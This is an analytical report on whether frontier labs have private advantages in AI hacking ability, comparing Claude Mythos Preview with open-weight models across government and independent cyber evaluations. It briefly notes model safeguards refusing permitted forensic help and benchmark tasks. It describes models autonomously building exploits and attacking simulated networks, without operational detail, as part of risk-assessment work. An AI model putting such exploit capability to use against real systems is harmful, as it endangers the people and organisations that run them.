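# Whether frontier AI labs have private advantages in cybersecurity capability

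## What is being compared, and with whom

Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, now have models that can find security flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, one of these labs, announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the general public, largely because of its skill at hacking. The announcement made it a pressing question whether outsiders could build the same ability from public data and published methods. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out a programme in which eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling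 dangerous models, did not require the restriction, according to a footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said OpenAI was finalising a similar model for a similarly small group. Anthropic later announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in June, and in October it opened three tiers of access to qualifying security professionals.

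Critics replied within days. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, reported that small public models recovered much of the showcased analysis once his company AISLE, which sells a system of this kind, had isolated the relevant code. The security writer Bruce Schneier took up the point in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026). He called the launch a PR play but granted that the new models write effective attacks without human help. He was blunter by June, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the common belief that Mythos was better at finding flaws was "just not true", and complaining that Anthropic would not release its data.

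The complaint is fair, but it also weakens his own verdict, because nobody can use unreleased data to show that Mythos is no better. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, the technical post published with the launch, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic withheld the details because more than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet. They instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. The hashes will let Anthropic prove later that it held the files in April, but nobody can use them to check the contents until Anthropic publishes the files.

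Some of this quarrel is about facts, but a good deal of it comes from people comparing different things.

### What a model consists of

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that training gradually adjusts. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code. Developers then use post-training to teach it particular skills and behavior, for instance by rewarding it for solving practice problems.

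Labs publish little about either stage. Anthropic describes the training data for Mythos Preview as a "proprietary mix" of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated, and says it then did "substantial" post-training. It gives no quantities and names no datasets. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack, and that the ability emerged from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Outsiders cannot check this directly, but if it is true, whatever is private about the ability lies mostly in Anthropic's general training rather than in a secret hacking dataset.

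A model's weights do nothing until software runs them, and without a scaffold the model can only answer with text. A scaffold is the software that lets it act. Aspen Digital, a policy organisation, calls this a "harness" and describes it as a layer that connects the model to tools, memory, a workspace and guardrails. Anthropic used a simple scaffold for Mythos Preview. It put the program under test and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, and prompted the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. The model first ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies of the model then worked through the files, starting with the most likely, and a final copy judged whether each reported bug was real and worth attention.

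A competent programmer could rebuild that scaffold from the description, but nobody could rebuild the model's weights that way. Mythos Preview is a closed model, meaning Anthropic keeps the weights and others can use the model only through services Anthropic controls. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

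Vulnerability discovery means finding a security flaw in software. Exploit development means turning a known flaw into a working attack, such as one that lets the attacker read private data or run code on someone else's machine. A newly discovered flaw may still be hard to exploit. In one result Anthropic showcased, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, software that many services use to process video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to build a working exploit from the flaw.

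A proof-of-concept is a halfway stage, which shows that a bug can be reached or reproduced. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that older tests of AI models usually stopped there. A model can pass such a test without being able to harm anyone.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was a leap is much stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws. Anthropic gave two models a set of known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. The test target lacked the browser's process sandbox and some other defences, so the result does not mean that Mythos Preview found 181 ways to break into a real user's computer. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI pooled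 about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a wide range of 3 to 13 months.

Epoch AI was unsure about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also brought a surge of spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. So a critic who talks about finding flaws and an Anthropic engineer who talks about exploiting them can both be largely right.

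### What the tests measure

Two kinds of test recur in this debate. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the model has to break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has CTF tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest level suits technical people with little security experience, and the hardest, expert level, typically requires ten or more years of it. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*; before April 2025, no model could complete a task at that level. But each task tests a specific skill in isolation, and a real intrusion combines many skills.

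Cyber ranges test the stringing together. A range is a simulated computer network on which the model must carry out a whole attack. AISI's best-known one, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to conquer. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version managed 6 of 10, as AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

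These networks are easy targets because the model starts with a foothold inside, no human defenders are watching, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but it could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Four kinds of outsider

"Outsiders" could mean anyone from a student with a laptop to the government of a large country. It helps to separate them into four levels of resources, because public methods may let a well-resourced outsider do things that a poorly resourced one can't.

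The lowest level is one person with a downloaded model. This person can write prompts, adapt a published scaffold and pay for computing time, renting servers if the model is too big for a home machine, but cannot train a model from scratch. The running costs are modest. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported AISI's figure of about $42 for each successful simulated attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Lack of expertise may matter less than it used to. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning, but they were using a restricted model that this person does not have.

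A small skilled team can do more. Its members know security well enough to build their own scaffold and to tell a real flaw from a plausible false alarm. They can also give an open-weight model extra post-training on public security data, but they cannot afford the pre-training run that produces the base model.

A well-funded company can pay for one. Z.ai, the Chinese maker of the open-weight model GLM-5.2, had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of $65 billion in July 2026, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). A company like that is outside Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is not the ordinary outsider people have in mind when they say anyone could do this.

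A state ranks highest, since it can buy everything a company can, and its intelligence services may also have their own stock of unpublished flaws and exploits or may steal a lab's weights. A state that reached the frontier this way would be dangerous, but its success would not be evidence about whether public methods are enough.

### Three meanings of "public methods suffice"

The claim that public methods suffice can mean that outsiders can match today's best model, that they can match it after a delay, or that they can reach a level of ability that is already dangerous, however capable the best model is by then.

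A joint test of Kimi K3, a Moonshot model from July 2026 that anyone would soon be able to download, shows why the last of these differs from matching the best models. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The most capable models managed to run code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. But Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" in one of its ten attempts, and the testers concluded that it could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it a way in.

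Whether a model counts as "dangerous" depends heavily on the threshold. Being able to break into a poorly defended company network is a low one. OpenAI sets a far higher one for the "Critical" level of its safety rules. One way for a model to reach that level is to find unknown flaws and build working exploits, without human help, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Both thresholds stay fixed while the best models keep improving, so outsiders can reach them without catching up to those models.

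The most direct measurements concern whether open-weight models match closed models after a delay. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the delay at four to seven months. In December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Moonshot's newer model had matched, on three new ranges, a closed model that Anthropic released in June, although Anthropic had a stronger model by December.

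All of these results concern public models, whose training methods may still be private. A model's weights do not reveal how its maker produced them. Moonshot or Z.ai may have private datasets, unpublished training techniques or large quantities of text from a closed model. If they do, Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that a second company has found its own way to the ability, but not whether a third could get there from the published literature. Only a fully open model, whose developer publishes the training data and training code along with the weights, would come close to settling that question, because others could inspect the whole training process and, with enough money, repeat it.

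The difference between outsiders who can build a model and those who can only download one would matter if developers stopped releasing new weights or governments blocked access to them. Aspen Digital notes that in mid-July the US government was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-source models, and a developer could also decide to keep its next model closed. Outsiders who can only download would then be limited to the last release, while those who know how to build could continue making new models. As long as new weights remain available, the difference may seem unimportant to someone defending a hospital network, since an attacker can use downloaded weights without knowing where they came from.

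The answer also determines what restricting a model can achieve. Restriction might keep an ability from attackers for years if it depends on something only one lab knows, but if the lab was merely early, it gives defenders some months to fix flaws. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as this kind of preparation time. Anthropic seems to expect the shorter delay, since Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models at the level of Mythos would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Defenders were using the time slowly. By Aspen Digital's account, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects by 22 May, and 75 flaws had been patched. Several maintainers had asked for the reports to come more slowly. Restrictions can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face, a large online library of AI models, investigated a break-in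 to its systems in July, the safeguards on commercial frontier models blocked its requests for forensic help, and it had to use GLM-5.2 instead.

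## What evidence would separate private methods from a head start

A lab whose model hacks better than any other may know something its rivals don't. It may also have spent more money or started earlier, or testers may have given its model better conditions. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about how long the lead will last, whether rivals will reach the same ability on their own, and what outsiders would get if they repeated the work from public sources with as much computing power as the lab used.

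| Explanation of the lead | How long it lasts | Do rivals get there independently? | Matched-budget replication from public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret methods or data | Until the secret leaks or someone rediscovers it, possibly years | Seldom, and at no predictable time | Falls short |
| More money | As long as the spending gap outruns falling costs | Yes, if they can spend as much | Matches the lab |
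| Earlier start | Some months | Yes, several within a short time | Matches the lab |
| Unequal testing | Until someone retests fairly | They are already there | Unnecessary, since existing models match |

### What each explanation predicts

Anthropic's rivals independently developed models that could complete the attack on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network. AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, in the same spring that Mythos Preview first did so. By the summer, UK AISI / CAISI counted four publicly released closed models that had completed it. These results are hard to reconcile with a secret that only Anthropic holds, but several big labs could still all have unpublished know-how that a small team lacks.

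Money could also explain a lab's lead. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. However, money also buys methods. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, describes labs using large amounts of compute to test which training recipes work before they commit to an expensive run. A recipe can therefore be secret and still be a product of the lab's spending. So a "matched budget" has to specify whether it covers those experiments or only the final training run. A team that can afford only the final run may fail because it lacks the recipe, while a team that can also afford the experiments might rediscover it. If the richer team succeeds, the lab's lead came from money.

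Spending doesn't guarantee a lead. Transformer reports that xAI's Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some people suspect that xAI lacked the other labs' algorithmic improvements. That is unproven, but Grok 4's results are what one would expect if methods mattered as well as money.

A head start should fade, because the training compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that it falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from a research institute concerned with AI risk, put the yearly fall at 16- to 60-fold by tracking the model that reached each capability level with the least compute. At Epoch AI's rate, a rival with a tenth of a lab's compute could match the lab's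 current model in about 15 months. At 60-fold a year, it would take less than seven months. Both estimates concern general ability rather than hacking, and some of the fall probably comes from methods that developers never published, so an outsider who relied on public methods would be slower.

Unequal testing is the easiest explanation to check, since nobody has to train a model. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, they ran the American closed models with safeguards off, although the public versions have them on. They ran only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of the way it was hosted. When AISI measured how far open-weight models lag, it made no special effort to elicit their best performance, so it thinks it slightly underestimated their capabilities.

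### Changing one thing at a time

The cleanest experiment changes one factor and holds the others fixed. In AI hacking, the factors are the model, the security data in its training, the scaffold, and the run-time budget, meaning the resources testers let the model use on each task.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues came close to this design in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025). They ran one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, in one public scaffold and tested five modifications separately: giving the model more attempts at each task, giving it more steps per attempt, letting it rewrite its instructions after a failure, training it further on 33 of its own successful runs, and letting it redesign its own workflow. They compared the results at a fixed allowance of eight hours on a high-end AI chip, which cost under $36. On 36 tasks from a competition for high-school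 students, rewriting the instructions helped most, raising the success rate by more than 40% from a baseline of 0.58.

Part of that gain comes from the scoring. The baseline counts single attempts, while the improved figure counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. That is fair for an attacker who can retry freely on their own copy of a program, but not for one who gets locked out of a login page after a few wrong passwords. The model is too old and the tasks are too easy for the result to be much evidence about 2026, but the same design would work with newer models and harder tasks.

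Changing only the budget can have a large effect on scores. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), an end-to-end test of real-world security work, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 11.0% of tasks with a budget of $5 per task and 19.2% with $10. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on Cybench, a set of 39 CTF tasks. The open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% with a limit of $0.80 per task and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, solved 76.2% at the $2.10 limit, so DeepSeek about matched it at the lower limit and beat it by ten points at the same limit.

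Changing one thing at a time can mislead when ingredients interact, as when someone has tuned a scaffold to a particular model. The remedy is to test every model in every scaffold. Suppose a lab's model solves 60% of tasks in the lab's scaffold and 50% in a public one, while an open-weight model solves 35% and 20% respectively. The gap between the lab's model in the lab's scaffold and the open-weight model in the public one is 40 points. The scaffold accounts for 10 or 15 of those points and the model for the other 30 or 25, depending on which one the tester swaps first.

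The effect of security data is harder to isolate. Measuring it requires training the same base model with and without the data, which no outsider can do with a closed model. Moonshot came close to this experiment when it removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Outsiders could run the experiment on a small open model, but the result might not hold for a large one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses training methods that help little or even hurt in small runs but help a lot in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A small replication would make that method look barely useful, even though it might be what put the lab ahead.

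### Why real comparisons are messier

Almost no published comparison between labs uses models that differ in only one factor. Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview differ in their maker, training data, compute, post-training and release date, and the choice of scaffold and spending limit can add further differences. Labs have little commercial reason to release a second version of a model with one part of its training left out.

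Labs also hide the quantities that would let others adjust for the differences. They usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The article reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute and most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, which amounts to claiming a private advantage, but McCandlish conceded that the company can't see the other developers' figures.

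Statistics can make up for some of the missing experiments. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation:

log-odds of a correct answer = constant + b × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

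The compute term represents money, the period effect represents progress that all developers share, and the company effect represents what one company consistently achieves beyond others with the same compute. Dividing an effect by b, the coefficient on log10 compute, and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. With b estimated at 0.789 and the period effect for the newest models at 0.692, shared progress was worth 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5 times the compute. Company effects explained about 14% of the variation across all models, but at the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance.

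These results are limited evidence about hacking in 2026, although they seem to show that spending matters more than secrets. The data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The company effect also combines secrets with good engineering and training on other models' outputs. Anthropic's effect is 0.740, equivalent to nearly nine times the compute, but its standard error is 0.663, so it can't be statistically distinguished from zero.

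The compute figures for the big closed models are also outsiders' estimates. If they are too high, as McCandlish's remarks suggest for Anthropic, then the equation counts gains from efficiency as gains from compute. Mertens and colleagues found the same broad pattern after dropping the estimated figures, but this excluded large closed models, which are the subject of this question.

Labs have recently begun to disclose a little more. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a curve of Anthropic's pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. OpenAI had published its own curve a month earlier. If two models had the same loss but one was far better at hacking, the difference would probably come from post-training or from the test. Loss can't narrow down the cause further because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning,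 the reward-based part of post-training.

### How far a result should move opinion

Such evidence can be weighed with Bayes' rule. The odds of one hypothesis against another after a new result equal the odds before it, multiplied by the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose it is equally likely that public methods are enough to match a lab's model and that outsiders can't match it without a secret the lab holds. An open-weight model then matches the lab's after five months. If public methods are enough, suppose this result had a probability of 0.5. If the lab has a secret, the probability is only slightly lower, say 0.4, because the other developer may have rediscovered the secret or may have one of its own. The ratio of 0.5 to 0.4 shifts the odds from 1 to 1 to only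 1.25 to 1, which raises the probability that public methods are enough from 50% to about 56%.

Suppose instead that a small team, using only public data, matches the lab on a fresh private test. If public methods suffice, the probability of this result might be 0.6, since the team could still make mistakes or run out of money. If the lab has a private method, the probability might be 0.05. The ratio is 12, so even odds become 12 to 1 that public methods suffice, or about 92%. Seeing both results would raise the odds to 15 to 1, the product of the two ratios, provided that under either hypothesis one result doesn't make the other more likely.

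A failure would tell us less. The team would fail with probability 0.4 if public methods suffice and 0.95 if the lab has a private method, so a failure would favour a private method by about 2.4 to 1. Small teams fail for many reasons, and one failed replication is a poor basis for concluding that a lab has a private method.

The successful replication is strong evidence almost entirely because the team would have only a 0.05 probability of matching the lab if public methods didn't suffice. That probability is so low only if the test is sound. If the answers had leaked into public data, the team might match the lab with probability 0.7 if public methods suffice and 0.5 if they don't. The ratio would then be 1.4, making the replication barely better evidence than the five-month lag.

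### Traps

Test answers do leak into training data. Kassianik and colleagues gave models the questions from a public 2017 exercise in investigating a cyberattack, but no tools to investigate with. The models still answered a substantial number correctly, some many more than others. A developer can also tune a model to well-known tests without training on the answers. Clark wrote in *Import AI 465* that Kimi K3 had a brittleness that suggested such tuning to him, though he co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer. Kimi K3's overall hacking score from UK AISI / CAISI rests on a single public benchmark, which offers little protection against leaks or tuning. New private tasks offer more protection, but perhaps only the first time they are used, because testers who send them to a closed model through its developer's service reveal them to the developer.

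A test can also become too easy to show which model is more capable. AISI has six tasks that it estimates would take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and also solved the sixth once AISI lifted its limit on how much text the model could process. An outsider's model that matched Mythos Preview's scores might still be less capable. AISI keeps the limit low so that scores stay comparable, but recent models gain the most from a higher limit, so this may also make their lead look smaller than it is.

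Hints can make a replication much easier than the original task. The best-known case is AISLE's replication, which gave models the relevant code. Even a few words of advice may matter. In *CyberGym-E2E*, agents that had failed a task overwhelmingly failed again when they simply retried it, but they improved when they received targeted feedback on the first attempt. A fair replication would give its model no more help than Anthropic gave Mythos Preview.

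Refusals can make benchmark scores a misleading measure of ability. In the Cybench runs by Kassianik and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused all 117 attempts before using a single tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4%, while the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 79.5%. But Sol refused 106 of its 117 attempts and succeeded in the other 11. Those 11 may have been easy, so we can't conclude that Sol would have solved the rest. Still, ranking the models' ability by these scores would place two of the strongest closed models far below an open-weight one. Testers can avoid this problem by getting the developer to switch the safeguards off, as the British and American institutes did, or by reporting refusals separately.

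Finally, secrets spread as researchers change employers, publish papers and talk. Sholto Douglas, whom Transformer quotes on the need for experiments before a large run, worked at DeepMind before he joined Anthropic, and he made the remark on a podcast. Nothing suggests that he revealed anything confidential, but just hearing what a rival finds worth doing can help a lab avoid some dead ends. It is therefore hard to tell what a lab's quick catching-up shows. Two labs that reach an ability around the same time may not have done so independently, and a lead that began with a real secret can look like only a head start once the secret is out.

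### The evidence worth having

Much of the best evidence is inside the labs, and outsiders who are allowed to see it may not be free to publish it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the research non-profit METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. So Anthropic evidently believes it has such information, whether or not any of it concerns hacking. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of them depended on the missing material. An inquiry into hacking methods could work the same way.

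From most to least telling, the evidence would be:

1. A small team matches a lab's model on a fresh private test, using only public data and published methods, and reports what it spent. A university or non-profit that makes fully open models could do the training if someone donated the computing time. AISI or CAISI could write the test and run it.
2. A lab retrains its own model without its unpublished data and methods, at the same compute, and measures what it loses. Either outcome would be informative, but only the lab can do this and it has an interest in the answer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed outside evaluators with access like that of its internal risk assessment teams. They could check such an experiment if Anthropic widened their task, which for now is to verify safety practices, report incidents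 and monitor a few measurements.
3. Testers run closed and open-weight models in the same set of scaffolds, with equal budgets, equal effort and safeguards off. AISI and CAISI are well placed to do it, because they have already tested closed models with safeguards off. This would expose unequal testing and show how much of a lead lies in the model, though not how the lab produced it.
4. Labs publish the compute they used for experiments and for final runs, and describe their security data. Only the labs have these figures, though an auditor could confirm them. They would help to separate money from methods.
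5. Several developers reach the same ability, with some record of whether they hired from one another or trained on one another's models. Journalists and researchers can establish the dates, but the companies would have to supply the rest.
6. An open-weight model matches a closed one some months later. Anyone with access to both can measure this, which is why it is the commonest evidence in the debate, but a secret, a bigger budget and an early start can all produce the same few months.

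## How far open-weight models trail on hacking tests

Researchers can measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones without a lab's cooperation, and several groups did so for hacking in 2026. Most of their estimates fall between four and seven months, but they agree less closely than they appear to, because the groups used different tests and did not all count the months in the same way. On particular skills, the gap has ranged from almost nothing to longer than anyone could yet measure.

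### Computing the lag

Suppose the best open-weight model available scores s on some test. Its lag on that test is:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model to score at least s

Scores are noisy, so testers match an open-weight model to a closed model with about the same score. AISI did this in July 2026 for GLM-5.2 and for V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The table combines AISI's matches with release dates from Epoch AI and, for GLM-5.2, from CAISI.

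| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with a similar score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 (16 June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 131 days, or 4.3 months |
| "The Last Ones" | GLM-5.2 (16 June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 204 days, or 6.7 months |
| 70 narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | About 5 months |
| "The Last Ones" | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None: it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September 2025) | At least 7 months |

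AISI summarized the lag as four to seven months. That fits GLM-5.2 well, but DeepSeek's model did worse on the range than a closed model seven months older, which was not among the best at hacking when it came out.

Each narrow task tests one skill, such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Eighteen of the 70 tasks suit technical people who know little about security, and only eight are at expert level. The models had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels.

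On "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 followed the same path as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the attack begins with scouting and breaking into a web application, and the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or could not keep a long plan going. If the problem was planning, the longer lag on the range has little to do with hacking skill. AISI also gave the range less weight than the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges.

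The lag seems to have shortened from the six to ten months that AISI measured in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

But the lag can be computed only after an open-weight model catches up. As of July, none had matched Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, the two closed models behind the spring's big jump, so nobody could compute a lag for them. AISI warned that its figure was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would repeat that jump. They had matched a February model after four months, but could still take two years to match an April one.

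### What weak elicitation does to the figures

The open-weight models probably did somewhat worse in AISI's tests than they could have, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them. AISI also did not run them through their developers' own services, and a badly configured copy can perform worse than the original. AISI published no measurement of how much these choices affected the results.

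Token limits may matter more. A model that writes three times as much text to do the same work gets only a third as far before it hits the limit. AISI checked this on its full set of 96 narrow tasks by allowing 50 million tokens per task, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones. It reported no similar check for "The Last Ones", where each run could use up to 100 million tokens.

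The size of the effect can be estimated from a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, which The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes. Lyptus used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts to estimate each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon of the leading models has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. When Lyptus let OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. In months of progress, that is worth:

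log₂(10.5 / 3.1) × 5.7 ≈ 1.76 × 5.7 ≈ 10 months

So increasing the token budget fivefold improved performance by more than the whole lag. Closed models also gain from a higher limit, so raising it would not simply erase the gap. Still, under a tight limit, a model that uses many tokens can easily score like one released several months earlier.

Lyptus's own estimate of the lag is also 5.7 months, the same as the doubling time, so the best open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones could. That ratio may be a more useful measure of the lag than a number of months, because being half a year behind meant much less when abilities doubled every 9.8 months, the average pace since 2019.

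### Kimi K3 and the steps of an exploit

How far a model trails also depends on what counts as success, and the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is a clear example. The test's 41 Chrome flaws came from ExploitBench, a public Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that records how far a model gets towards a working attack. The model must reach the faulty code and crash the program, then gain the ability to read and change memory at will, then redirect what the program does next, and finally run code of its own choosing. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). GLM-5.2 had scored 24%.

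The overall score gives credit for partial progress, which hides the most important difference. Kimi K3 reached the final stage on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models reached it on 20 on average. Kimi K3's true success rate was probably below 7%, compared with nearly 50% for the leading models, because a model with a 7% chance on each flaw would fail on all 41 only about one time in twenty. One suggested cause, reported by The Decoder, is that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's answers, which would contain few advanced attacks because Anthropic's filters block them.

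On "The Last Ones" the gap was smaller. UK AISI / CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed the test once in ten attempts. If that counts as catching up, an open-weight model caught up only 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, counting to the day Moonshot released Kimi K3. Ten attempts are too few to tell whether Kimi K3 was as reliable as Mythos Preview, which finished three times in ten. A model with a true success rate of 30% would finish at most once in about 15% of sets of ten attempts. Kimi K3 was almost certainly less reliable than the best closed models of July, which finished six and seven times in ten.

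Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, ran Kimi K3 on its own machines and came to a similar view. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did well on short technical tasks, including forging certificates and exploiting a browser. It also became the first open-weight model to solve a scenario in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on CyScenarioBench. GLM-5.2 had often finished the scouting or an early break-in but never a whole scenario.

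Kimi K3 solved none of the tasks in FrontierCyber, where models look for flaws in real systems and must show that each one does harm. Irregular thought closed models were ahead mainly because they worked more reliably and efficiently over long stretches, and less because they knew more about security. GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 fits this explanation.

### Catching up with Mythos

Open-weight models repeated the spring's jump in capability sooner than Kimi K3's score of zero suggested. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. By late September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could.

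*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) cites results in which GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a second test, of 100 tasks based on open-source programs, GLM-5.3 took full control in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both scored zero. Z.ai's models therefore went from no successes on this test in June to nearly as many as Mythos Preview in August. The lag was between four and five months, counting from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April.

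Anthropic competes with Z.ai and may like to portray a downloadable rival as dangerous, but the finding also amounts to admitting that a competitor had matched the model Anthropic would not release. Researchers at Epoch AI also found GLM-5.3 capable of serious attacks. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 worked out flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, and built attacks on six recent releases. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer. Working from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where to look.

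Closed models had moved on by August. Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the results:

| Benchmark | What the model does | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finds known flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Turns known flaws into attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
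| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Develops attacks | 130 tasks | 247 tasks |

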